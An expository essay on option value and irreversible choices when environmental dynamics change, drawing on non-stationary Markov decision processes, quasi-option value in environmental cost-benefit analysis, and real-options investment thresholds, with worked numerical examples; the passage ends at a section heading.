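# Option value and irreversibility when the environment's dynamics change

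## What it means to keep an option open while the world changes

An option is a later choice that is still available, whether or not anyone ever uses it. An irreversible action is one whose effects can't be undone, or can be undone only with significant expense or effort. Both ideas underlie the familiar advice to delay irreversible actions and keep options open when the future is uncertain, because those options will probably help with whatever one ends up wanting. Economists study this advice in decisions to build, invest and save, and computer scientists study it in programs that learn by trial and error. Ecologists study a similar idea in seeds that germinate in different years.

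The advice to keep options open also has a mathematical version. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in certain environments with fixed rules, the best course of action under most goals keeps a range of options available. Fixed rules mean that the same action in the same situation always has the same possible results, with the same probabilities. Few real settings are like that, since rivers silt up and a road that was quick last year is slow this year. Does keeping options open stay useful for most goals once the effects of actions change?

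### A commuter, a car and a railway line

A hypothetical commuter who can also take the train is thinking of selling her old car. If a dealer would pay her 3,000 for it and charge her 3,400 for a similar one, the sale would cost 400 to undo. But if she gives up her parking space in a building where spaces never come free, she can't get it back at any price. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, and the cost of reversal is its natural measure. That cost can change. In the week after a railway line closes, many more people nearby want cars, and undoing the sale may cost 2,000 instead of 400.

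The usual formal model for such repeated choices is the Markov decision process. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives its standard form, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a) is a number that measures how good it is to take action a in state s. The commuter's state could record where she is (at home, at work on time, at work late) and whether she owns a car, which makes six states. Her actions are to drive, take the train, sell the car or buy one. If she takes the train from home, she gets to work on time with probability 0.95 and late with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

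A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect, with less weight on later ones:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9 per month, a reward of 100 a year away counts for about 28 today. So an option that won't be useful for years is worth little to someone with a low γ, however useful it might turn out to be.

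In this model, the commuter's options are the states she can still reach, and an action is irreversible to the degree that returning to the earlier state is difficult or impossible. When the rules change, the transition function must depend on time, so P(s′ | s, a) becomes P_t(s′ | s, a). *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines a non-stationary Markov decision process this way, with a reward function that also depends on time.

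### Four kinds of change

How well the commuter can prepare depends on what she knows about the change beforehand. If the railway company announces that the line will close on March 1, the change follows a known schedule and she can plan for the exact day. If instead the line has old signals with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing permanently each working morning, the change is random with known probabilities. She cannot predict the day, but she knows the hazard rate, which is the probability per step that a given change occurs. The chance of failure within twenty working mornings is about 2%.

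The commuter is worse off if a new operator takes over the line and nobody has any record of how it runs trains. She must then learn how the service changes while relying on it. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang) notes that learning is impossible if the environment changes with no regularity at all, so every method has to assume some. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated test environments, distinguishes whether the decision-maker can detect a change from whether it can know the new value. In one example, someone has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The walker may be told that the ice has become more slippery but not how slippery, may be told the exact new probability of sliding, or may be told nothing.

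The remaining kind of change is one that an opponent chooses. The owner of the only car park near the commuter's office gains from her losses, and can raise the fee on the day the line closes. To be careful, planners sometimes imagine an opponent where there is none. Lecarpentier and Rachelson treat nature as the opponent. Their planner knows today's transition function but not its future, and prepares for the worst evolution that a limit on the speed of change allows. If the train's chance of arriving on time is 95% now and can fall by at most 2 percentage points a month, the worst case after six months is 83%. Without such a limit, the worst case is a train that never arrives, and preparing for it would do little to help her choose between car and train.

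The same closure can belong to different kinds for different people. The company's directors know when it will happen, while the passengers know only that it might. The classification therefore depends at least as much on what the decision-maker knows as on the railway.

### Adding the date or the regime to the state

Where the commuter knows the schedule or the probabilities, she can turn the problem back into one with fixed rules. For a schedule, she adds the date to the state. "At home with a car" becomes "at home with a car on February 28", and "at home with a car on March 1" is a different state, from which the train no longer leads to work. In symbols,

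P*((s′, t+1) | (s, t), a) = P_t(s′ | s, a).

The function P* on the left never changes, because every change in the rules has become a difference between one dated state and another.

For random change she adds the regime, meaning the set of rules now in force. Choi and colleagues call regimes "modes". In their model the modes follow one another with fixed probabilities, which do not depend on anything the controller does. The chance of going from state s in mode m to state s′ in mode n is a product,

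X_mn × Y_m(s, a, s′),

where X_mn is the chance that mode m gives way to mode n and Y_m is the transition function that holds in mode m. If the commuter takes the train while the line is open, the chance that she arrives on time and that the line is still open afterwards is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949.

One drawback of adding regimes or dates to the state is that the model gets larger. The commuter's six states become 12 with two regimes, and 1,500 if she plans over 250 dated mornings. Choi and colleagues give the example of a pair of traffic lights on a half-blocked road, with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions. Treating the 24 combinations of mode and state as unrelated states would require estimating 1,152 transition probabilities by their formulas. Keeping modes and states separate reduces this to 393. Their modes are also hidden. The controller observes the waiting cars and must infer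 the mode from them, so the enlarged model is only partially observable. On larger problems, with several hundred states and a few modes, their learning procedure still worked, while the general procedure for partially observable models did not finish in a reasonable time.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that with fixed rules, discounting and no final date, there is always a best policy that ignores the date. This is no longer true in general once the rules change. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a loss of time consistency, meaning that the best action in the same state may differ from one step to the next. It is also impossible to explore future dates in advance. A player can learn what each date brings in a game that restarts, because the same dates recur, but the commuter goes through this March only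 once and has no data from it until it comes.

Including the date in the state also makes every action in the enlarged model literally irreversible, because she can never return to "at home with a car on February 28" once that day has passed. To say that selling the car is harder to undo than taking the train, one has to compare the states without their dates. A theorem about fixed rules may therefore apply to the enlarged model and still have little bearing on options in the ordinary sense.

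The remaining two kinds of change are harder to include in the state. A planner who does not know the law of change can add her beliefs about it to the state, but she then needs a starting belief over all the laws she considers possible, and there are infinitely many belief states. A planner facing an opponent cannot write down fixed probabilities until she has specified how the opponent chooses.

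### What outcomes are worth and what actions lead to

Drift, the general word for change over time in an environment, covers two different things. If the commuter's employer stops caring about punctuality, arriving late does her less harm, while trains and roads run as before. If the operator cuts half the trains, being on time matters as much as before, but the train gets her there on time less often. In the Markov decision process, the employer changes the reward function and the operator changes the transition function. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies these two as the changes that affect the best policy. A record of past decisions may also shift in other ways, such as how often each state turns up or how earlier decision-makers chose, but those shifts do not change the best policy.

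A change in the transition function can close a route, whereas a change in rewards leaves every route open but may make the destination worthless. Researchers have often studied only one of these changes. Of the eleven earlier models that Keplinger and colleagues list, three let only rewards change, four let only transitions change and four let both change. (They count Lecarpentier and Rachelson's model as transition-only, although its definition also lets rewards depend on time.) The three reward-only models are all bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines. In the plain version, no choice affects which machines are available next time, so the player cannot lose an option.

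An agent may not be able to tell from payoffs alone which sort of change has occurred. The expected reward of an action is an average over its possible results, so it changes when either the worth or the probability of those results changes. Lecarpentier and Rachelson show that if rewards change at a rate of at most L_r and transition probabilities at a rate of at most L_p, then expected rewards change at a rate of at most L_r + L_p. If a commuter scores her mornings each month and the score falls, she cannot tell from the score whether her boss has become stricter about lateness or her train is late more often.

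### Three effects on an option

Change favors flexibility when it can make a different choice right later. Pettet and colleagues describe a city that stations its ambulances in anticipation of accidents and then meets unexpected congestion, so that a plan suited to the old traffic now wastes time. A city that can still move its ambulances is better off than one that has built permanent stations, provided it learns of the congestion in time to act.

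Change can also destroy an option before anyone uses it. The city may bar old cars from the center, or the car may rust through in the garage. The commuter has then paid for months of insurance and parking to keep an option that was never used. An option that is likely to disappear is worth less to keep, which may be a reason to use it at once or sell it while it still has a buyer.

Change can also make what someone has learned out of date. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey programs that adapt by consulting a record of their past experience. They note that old evidence may become stale or misleading, that it may become useful again if an earlier regime returns, and that signs of a change sometimes come only after irreversible choices. Waiting is valuable largely because one can learn something in the meantime, so it is less valuable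 if that knowledge goes out of date before it can be used. But stale knowledge can also be a reason to stay flexible. If the commuter's record of the trains is out of date, she has less reason to rely on the train alone.

How quickly old knowledge becomes less useful depends on how much the environment changes. Pettet and colleagues measure a change by adding up the absolute differences in probability. On their frozen lake, a walker who used to move in the intended direction every time now does so one time in three and otherwise slides to one side or the other, so the sum is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. They prove that if no such sum exceeds η and no reward exceeds R in size, the value of taking an action and then acting optimally changes by at most γηR/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and η = 4/3, this limit is 120. But values here always lie between −10 and 10, so they can't change by more than 20,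 and the bound is informative only when η is below about 0.22. Pettet and colleagues concede that the bound is loose. In their experiments, a mixture of old values and fresh search beat the methods they compared it with when computing time was short, so old knowledge can remain useful after a larger change, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A small calculation with invented figures shows the three effects together. The commuter believes the line will close next month with probability p. If she sells the car now, she cannot buy another in time. Keeping it for the month costs 20. The probability that she will still be allowed to drive into the city is q, whether or not the line closes. If the line closes and she is allowed to drive, the car saves her b. Keeping the car therefore gains her p × q × b − 20 on average.

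| What she expects | p | q | b | Gain from keeping the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line stays open | 0 | 1 | 100 | −20 |
| The line may close | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | +10 |
| The line may close, and the city may ban old cars | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | −5 |
| The line may close, and her knowledge of the roads is out of date | 0.3 | 1 | 60 | −2 |

In the last row b is lower because the closure puts thousands of new drivers on the road, so the quick routes she remembers are no longer quick when she needs them. Whether she gains or loses in each row depends on the figures. If keeping the car cost 15 a month instead of 20, she would gain 3 in the last row, and with a possible ban she would break even.

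## Damming a valley: irreversible development and the value of learning first

A government that floods a valley can't get it back. In *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Reiling and Anderson name two American cases that led to heated public argument: a plan for a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, and the Tellico Dam, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. In such cases, the revenue from the dam is fairly easy to predict. The future worth of the untouched valley is much harder to predict, but people may learn more about it if they wait.

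Cost-benefit analysts often replace the unknown worth with its average. Two papers from 1974 showed that this favors building too much. One was *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and the other was Claude Henry's paper on what he named the "irreversibility effect". In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985), Graham-Tomasi describes both results as a reduction in the net benefits of development once the planner accounts for learning.

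Arrow and Fisher's result depends on three assumptions: development is irreversible, the planner learns what the valley is worth before she makes a second choice, whether or not she has already built, and she develops either the whole valley or none of it. Under these assumptions, the prospect of learning never weakens the case for waiting and often strengthens it. If she can choose how much to develop, the result can fail, as it sometimes does for greenhouse gas emissions. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the planner should count this extra cost, not that irreversible projects are always wrong.

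They called the extra value of preservation "quasi-option value" because "option value" already meant something else. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Burton Weisbrod introduced option value in 1964 and that later research traced it to people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value arises even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

### Three ways to value an untouched valley

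In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) models the decision in two periods. The planner chooses x₁ now and x₂ later, where 0 means preserving the valley and 1 means building the dam. If x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. Her benefits are u₁(x₁) now and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) later, where θ stands for what she doesn't yet know.

The value of building now is

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

The value of preserving now depends on what she can do afterwards. If she will learn θ before she chooses again, it is

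V_l(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}].

If she can postpone the choice but will learn nothing in the meantime, it is

V_p(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

And if she must build now or never, it is

V_n(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

In a hypothetical valley, a dam built now yields 2 in the first period and 4 in the second, while a dam built in the second period yields only the 4. The untouched valley yields nothing in the first period and either 0 or 10 in the second, with equal odds. There is no discounting. Building now is therefore worth 6, and preserving the valley forever is worth 5 on average. Postponing the decision without learning anything is also worth 5, because the planner would choose the valley's average of 5 over the dam's 4. If she learns the valley's value before the second period, she keeps it if it is worth 10 and builds if it is worth 0, so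 waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes once the planner has postponed the dam:

QOV = V_l(0) − V_p(0) = 7 − 5 = 2.

The value of learning first can't be negative. A planner who knows θ can always make the choice she would have made without knowing it, so her average payoff is at least as high as the best she could average without that knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, get the same result from Jensen's inequality, the general theorem behind this argument. Building has the same value with or without learning, because a planner who has built has nothing left to decide, so learning can only add to the value of preserving.

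Traeger also defines a simple option value, which is what the chance to build later is worth to someone who learns nothing:

SOV = V_p(0) − V_n(0) = 5 − 5 = 0.

The usual net present value of the dam compares building now with never building, so NPV = V(1) − V_n(0) = 1. The planner should build now only if V(1) is greater than V_l(0). Subtracting V_n(0) from both sides gives Traeger's rule, which is to build only if

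NPV > QOV + SOV.

Here 1 is less than 2, so she should wait, although a conventional analysis would have told her to build.

The simple option value is zero in the valley example, but in other problems it often is not. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns 4 or 0 with equal odds, so starting it now gains 1 on average. If the investor waits a period and learns nothing, starting it then gains β, the discount factor, so the simple option value is β. Learning lets her skip the project when it would return nothing, which adds a quasi-option value of β/2. She should wait if the total, 1.5β, exceeds 1, which happens when β is above two thirds.

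In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. A planner who ignores learning compares 5 for preserving with 6 for building, so she builds. If she subtracts a tax of 2 from building, she compares 5 with 4 and correctly preserves. The margin of 1 is the same as if she had added the value of learning to preserving and compared 7 with 6.

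### The value of information and the Dixit–Pindyck option value

Quasi-option value is the value of information on condition that the planner preserves the valley for now. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that this differs from the most she should pay to learn what the valley is worth. If she expected to learn nothing, she would build and get 6. With learning, she gets 7. A study of the valley is therefore worth at most 1 to her, even though the quasi-option value is 2. Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is never less than the most she should pay.

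Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied firms' investments, defined option value in another way. They compare the best plan that allows for waiting and learning with the best plan for someone who must act now or never:

DPOV = max{V(1), V_l(0)} − max{V(1), V_n(0)}.

In the valley, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 7 − 6 = 1. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that this value and quasi-option value were formally equivalent. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms they share. That works if waiting is the best choice both with and without learning, but a planner who learned nothing about the valley would build. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate pointed out Fisher's error. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option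 value and the value of pure postponement, which can be negative. In the valley, the quasi-option value is 2 and the value of pure postponement is −1, since postponing without learning gives 5 instead of 6.

Under Traeger's rule, the planner should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive and can follow the ordinary net present value if it is zero. The Dixit–Pindyck value doesn't explain why waiting is better, because it combines the gain from learning with the loss from delay.

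The terminology remains confusing because definitions of quasi-option value differ. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, favors defining it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, building now or preserving forever. By that definition, the valley's quasi-option value is 1. Published figures are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

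### When the valley changes

The planner gives up 2 by waiting, because she loses the dam's revenue in the first period. In return, she has a one-in-two chance of learning that the valley is worth 10 and keeping it instead of building a dam worth 4. That gain of 6 is worth 3 on average, so waiting is better by 1. A different world could reduce this average gain in at least three ways without changing the loss of 2.

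If the valley's possible values are closer together, at 3 and 7, the average is still 5, but keeping a good valley gains only 3 over the dam. The value of preserving falls to ½ × 7 + ½ × 4 = 5.5, and building is the better choice. If the two values were 4.5 and 5.5, learning would be useless, since the planner would keep the valley in either case. Graham-Tomasi makes the same point in his 1993 survey with a more general model. The quasi-option value is zero unless some possible news would lead the planner to develop and some would lead her to hold back.

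The valley may also disappear while she waits. Suppose a wildfire or an invasive species ruins it with probability q, and she can still build afterwards. Preserving is then worth

(1 − q) × 7 + q × 4 = 7 − 3q,

which is less than 6 once q is above one third. This is a change in what her action leads to, because leaving the valley alone no longer reliably results in an intact valley. If the same event also ended her chance to build, for example because someone else bought the land, preserving would be worth only 7 − 7q. The limit would then be one seventh. How much risk she can accept therefore depends heavily on whether the alternative survives along with her.

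Graham-Tomasi leaves this kind of uncertainty out of his general model, in which the resource itself develops in a known way. He says a model would have to include this uncertainty to handle unknown thresholds below which a species dies out.

The third possibility is that the valley survives but its worth changes after the planner has learned it. A plant that promised a new medicine loses most of its value if chemists find a cheap way to make the compound. Suppose that, with probability r, chance draws the valley's worth again from 0 and 10 after she has made her second choice. A good report then means an average worth of 10 − 5r, and a bad one means 5r. While r is below 0.8, she still builds after a bad report, because 5r is less than 4. Preserving is worth

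½ × (10 − 5r) + ½ × 4 = 7 − 2.5r,

which is less than 6 once r is above 0.4. At r = 0.8 it reaches 5 and stays there, because beyond that point she would keep the valley whatever the report told her. The timing is crucial here. If the new draw came before the report, she would lose nothing by it, since the odds would still be equal and the report would still be accurate when she used it.

The next table shows one case of each change, chosen so that preserving with learning is worth 5.5 every time.

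| The valley | NPV of building now | SOV | QOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Wait |
| Worth 3 or 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Build |
| Ruined with probability 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Build |
| Worth redrawn with probability 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Build |

Quasi-option value falls from 2 to 0.5 when the spread narrows or the report goes out of date. When the valley may be ruined, quasi-option value stays fairly high. For small risks it even rises, to 2.4 at q = 0.2, because knowing whether the valley has survived is useful in itself. But preserving becomes less attractive overall, since a promise to preserve the valley forever is worth much less and the net present value of building rises. So a high quasi-option value doesn't by itself mean the planner should wait.

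Two changes that each leave preserving better than building can also remove its advantage when they occur together. With a 20% risk of ruin, preserving is worth 6.4, and with a 20% chance of a new draw it is worth 6.5. With both, it is worth 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6, which is no better than building.

These calculations and the proof that learning can't hurt both assume that the planner knows q and r. Suppose the valley's worth is always redrawn at random (r = 1), but she believes every report. She builds after a bad report and gets 4, and after a good one she keeps a valley worth 5 on average. She therefore averages 4.5, when she would have averaged 5 by ignoring the reports and keeping the valley.

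### When only building teaches

In Arrow and Fisher's model, a planner who leaves the valley alone learns about it at least as fast as one who builds. A. Myrick Freeman objected in 1984 that some information comes only from development. In their 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is.

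They think such cases are less common in disputes over wild land, where the main uncertainty is about what preservation is worth. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a plant without anyone building a dam. That seems right for the valley, but the research still costs money and may not happen. A planner who waits but pays for no study may learn nothing, in which case preserving is worth 5 rather than 7.

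### Is quasi-option value usable in practice?

Freeman also argued that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to a cost-benefit analysis. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this point, though they disagreed with him about whether quasi-option value could be negative. The OECD chapter quotes a later textbook by Freeman and colleagues that goes further and calls the calculation redundant. In the valley example, it is redundant because finding the quasi-option value of 2 requires first knowing that preserving with learning is worth 7, and anyone who knows that can compare 7 with 6 directly.

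*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) advises against using quasi-option value in applied work. In its example, a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now and, from the next period on, will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gains 600 on average, waiting to see the price gains 773, and committing now to build next period gains 545. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two, about 227. An investor who compared only that figure with the 600 would build at once, although waiting is worth more. To decide correctly, she would have to add the simple option value of 545, which brings the total back to 773. The paper recommends the Dixit–Pindyck value instead, which is 773 minus 600, or 173.

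This is a strong objection to using quasi-option value alone, but Traeger never proposes that. He accepts that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the easier decision rule, but prefers the other two for explaining the trade-off between learning and delay. Quasi-option value is also useful when an analyst has already replaced uncertain benefits with averages, because it measures the resulting error.

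Applied estimates are scarce. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper gives a partly hypothetical one for a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial, unlike ordinary corn, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat brings any such benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. Although they put the expected future benefits of development at $3.111 billion and those of preservation at only $0.763 billion, the option value is still $0.328 billion. The immediate benefits of development would therefore have to exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion to justify developing now. They admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant. The probabilities are also assumed, so the estimate is better evidence that option value can be large than of its actual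 size.

The OECD chapter describes two later studies that differ on how much quasi-option value matters. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa, and estimated how much less they would pay if they had to commit at once instead of learning for another year. This "commitment cost", which is closely related to quasi-option value, was more than 75% of what they would pay on average, though the sample was only 158 people. Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated quasi-option value for forests in Costa Rica and found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but made considerably less difference than how the forest's benefits to the rest of the world are counted and how fast its value rises as forests become scarcer.

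## Investing in a project whose value fluctuates

Unlike the planner in the valley, who got one report before making her final choice, a company that owns a copper deposit gets a new copper price every day. Suppose that opening a mine costs 100 million, which the company can never recover, and that the finished mine would be worth 110 million today. Opening it now would gain the company 10 million. But in a few years the mine may be worth 160 million or 60 million, and a company that has waited can open it in the first case and leave it alone in the second. How far above its cost should the mine's value rise before the company opens it?

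McDonald and Siegel (1982; journal version 1986) worked out an exact answer in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. They begin with a canal through Everglades National Park, a case much like the dam in the valley.

### Deriving the threshold

The model describes the mine's value V by geometric Brownian motion:

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here α is the trend, or average growth rate per year, and σ is the volatility. dz is a random shock with an average of zero, independent of all earlier shocks. Percentage changes therefore have the same distribution whether the mine is worth 50 million or 500 million. With no trend and a volatility of 20%, next year's value will be within about 20% of today's roughly two times out of three.

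The cost C is fixed, and the company's right to invest never expires. The company discounts the future at a rate ρ per year, so a ρ of 4% gives a yearly discount factor of about 0.96. The payout rate, ρ − α, is the income that a finished mine yields each year as a share of its value, which the company goes without while it waits.

Nothing in the model depends on the date, so the best rule is to invest once V reaches some fixed threshold V*. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, find this threshold by weighing a larger gain against a later one. If the value reaches V* at a random date T, the plan is worth

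D × (V* − C), where D = E[e^(−ρT)].

A higher V* gives a larger gain but a smaller D, because the company will probably have to wait longer. To calculate D, one compares today with a moment later. The discount factor at today's value must equal its average a moment from now, discounted for that moment. Itô's lemma, the standard rule for functions of a randomly moving quantity, turns this condition into the equation

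½σ²V²D″ + αVD′ − ρD = 0,

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to V. A power of V, written V^β, solves it if

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0.

This quadratic has one positive and one negative root. A nearly worthless mine would take a very long time to reach the threshold, so D must approach zero as V does, which rules out the negative root. D must be 1 at the threshold, so D = (V/V*)^β, where β is the positive root, which is greater than 1 as long as the trend is below the discount rate.

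The company now chooses V* to make (V/V*)^β × (V* − C) as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to V* to zero gives V* = β(V* − C), and therefore

V* = β/(β − 1) × C.

β measures how much the company loses to discounting when it holds out for a higher project value. If it raises its threshold by 1%, the discount factor falls by about β percent. Dixit and colleagues compare this to a shop that sells less when it raises its prices. The more sharply sales fall, the smaller the markup the shop should charge, and the same formula gives the best markup in both cases.

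With ρ = 4%, no trend and a volatility of 20%, the quadratic becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2 and the company should wait until the mine is worth 200 million. If the mine is worth 100 million now, waiting until it reaches 200 million is worth (100/200)² × 100 = 25 million. Waiting until 150 million is worth (100/150)² × 50 = 22.2 million, and waiting until 300 million is also worth 22.2 million. The right to open the mine is therefore worth 25 million, even though opening it today would gain nothing.

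When the mine is worth 150 million, the right to open it is worth 56.25 million, and opening it now would gain 50 million. The 6.25 million difference is the Dixit–Pindyck option value from the valley example, and it shrinks to zero as the mine's value rises to the threshold. Like quasi-option value, it comes entirely from learning, because a company that committed today to a later opening date would only delay its 50 million gain.

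### Volatility and the danger of losing the opportunity

Higher volatility raises the threshold because the company benefits from large rises in value but can ignore large falls. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb for a project with no trend is that the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost if the variance, σ², equals the interest rate. They note that the stock market's variance is about 0.04, which corresponds to a volatility of 20%.

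As in the valley, waiting is less attractive if the opportunity may disappear. Suppose a government may cancel unused mining rights, with a hazard rate of λ per year, but never cancels the rights to an open mine. The owner can then collect a gain at date T only if the right survives until T, which has probability e^(−λT). McDonald and Siegel show that this has the same effect as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + λ. With a volatility of 20% and a hazard rate of 10% a year, the quadratic becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.14, so β ≈ 3.19 and the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.46 times the cost.

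The table gives the threshold as a multiple of the cost, with an interest rate and a payout rate of 4%.

| Volatility | The right is safe | Hazard rate of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.09 |

Higher volatility and a higher hazard rate have opposite effects on how valuable a project must be before a company should invest, and these effects can cancel out. A company facing a volatility of 40% and a hazard rate of 12% should wait until the project is worth exactly twice its cost, as should one facing a volatility of 20% and a hazard rate of zero.

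The danger is a reason to invest sooner only if the company can escape it by investing. McDonald and Siegel mention an innovator whose product becomes useless when someone else introduces a better one, which can happen before or after launch. In the mining example, a cheap substitute for copper would ruin open and unopened mines alike. Without the danger, a mine with steady average profits is worth 25 times its yearly profit, so the company invests once profits reach 8 million a year. If only unused rights are in danger, it invests at 5.8 million. If open mines are equally exposed, a mine is worth only about 7 times its yearly profit. The company still invests when the mine is worth 1.46 times its cost, as it does when only unused rights are in danger, but the mine must now earn 20.4 million a year to be worth that much.

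A downward trend also weakens the case for waiting, though less than one might expect. With an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02, McDonald and Siegel find that the right to invest in a project whose value equals its cost is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. If the project's value falls by an average of 5% a year, the right is still worth 6.3 cents. Even when investors expect the value to fall 25% over the next year, it can be best to wait until it exceeds the cost by as much as 20%.

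### When the trend or the volatility changes

So far the value has fluctuated according to a fixed law, with constant α and σ. A market can also move from one regime to another. If λ is now the hazard rate of such a switch, the value F of the right to invest satisfies

½σ²V²F″ + αVF′ − ρF + λ(F_new − F) = 0,

where F_new is what the right would be worth in the new regime. At the threshold, F must equal V − C and its slope must be 1. Dixit and colleagues call these conditions value matching and smooth pasting.

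In a constructed example, the market is calm, with a volatility of 10%, but volatility has a 10% annual hazard of rising permanently to 40%. The company should wait to invest until the project is worth 1.98 times its cost, instead of the 1.42 times that would apply if volatility stayed at 10%. This is almost the same threshold as if volatility were already 20%. If the market is turbulent and has the same hazard of calming down, the threshold is 3.14 instead of 3.73. A company that looked only at current volatility would invest too early in the calm market and too late in the turbulent one.

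The possibility that profits will start to decline can lower the project value at which a company invests, yet raise the yearly profit it requires. Suppose that volatility is 20% and that profits have no trend today, but at a hazard rate of 10% a year they will start to shrink by 5% a year forever. The threshold falls from 2 to about 1.52 times the cost, because a company that waits may miss the good years. But the mine is now worth only about 15 times its yearly profit instead of 25, so it must earn about 10.1 million a year, rather than 8 million, before the company opens it.

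A project's value may also tend to return to a normal level after it rises or falls. Dixit and colleagues work through a case with an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Without this tendency, β is 2.16 and the threshold is 1.86 times the cost. With it, the elasticity that replaces β varies with the threshold, from 1.4 when the threshold is at the normal level to 8.54 when it is twice that level. A project so expensive that its threshold is twice the normal value should therefore go ahead at only 1.13 times its cost, because such a high value won't last and a higher one is unlikely.

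Stokey's *Wait and see* (2016) models a change that happens only once. Firms are unsure about a future tax rate and stop investing until the government settles it, if a decision is likely fairly soon. They then carry out the postponed projects in a temporary boom, which is larger if the tax turns out to be low.

For example, a warehouse costs 100 to build and will be worth 120 if a tax stays the same or 96 if it rises, with equal odds. Any rise will be backdated to today. Building now gains 8 on average. If the owner waits for the decision and builds only if the tax stays the same, the average gain is 10 before discounting. At a discount rate of 4% a year, that gain is worth 8.2 today if the decision comes in five years, so the owner should wait, but only 7.9 if it comes in six, so the owner should build now.

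All these thresholds depend on known probabilities. The economist Laura Delaney notes that, for projects that pay a fixed lump sum, an investor who instead prepares for the worst of several probability distributions may invest at a lower threshold.

### A higher threshold need not mean later investment

A more volatile project has a higher investment threshold, but its value also moves faster and may reach it sooner. Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, showed that more uncertainty can therefore increase the probability of investing.

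Suppose again that the company's right to open the mine is safe, the interest rate is 4% and the mine's value has no trend. The mine costs 100 million to open and is worth 80 million now. At a volatility of 10%, the company has about a 5% chance of opening it within ten years. At 20%, the threshold for opening it rises from 142 to 200 million, but the chance of reaching that threshold also rises, to about 9%. If the mine is worth 100 million now, the same increase in volatility lowers the chance from about 22% to 19%. Higher volatility raises the chance most when the mine is far from worth opening, because only a large rise in value can then make it worthwhile.

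*How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?* agrees that the total effect can go either way, but objects that a probability isn't the best measure of investment. The ten-year figure, for example, treats a mine opened next year and one opened nine years from now as equal, although the first starts producing copper eight years earlier. The paper also questions whether a rise in volatility should always raise systematic risk, the part of risk that investors can't remove by diversifying. This matters because, in McDonald and Siegel's analysis, if a project's value rises and falls with the stock market, more variance can raise the return that investors demand. That lowers the value of the right to invest and can outweigh the gain from volatility.

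### Construction lags and flexible production

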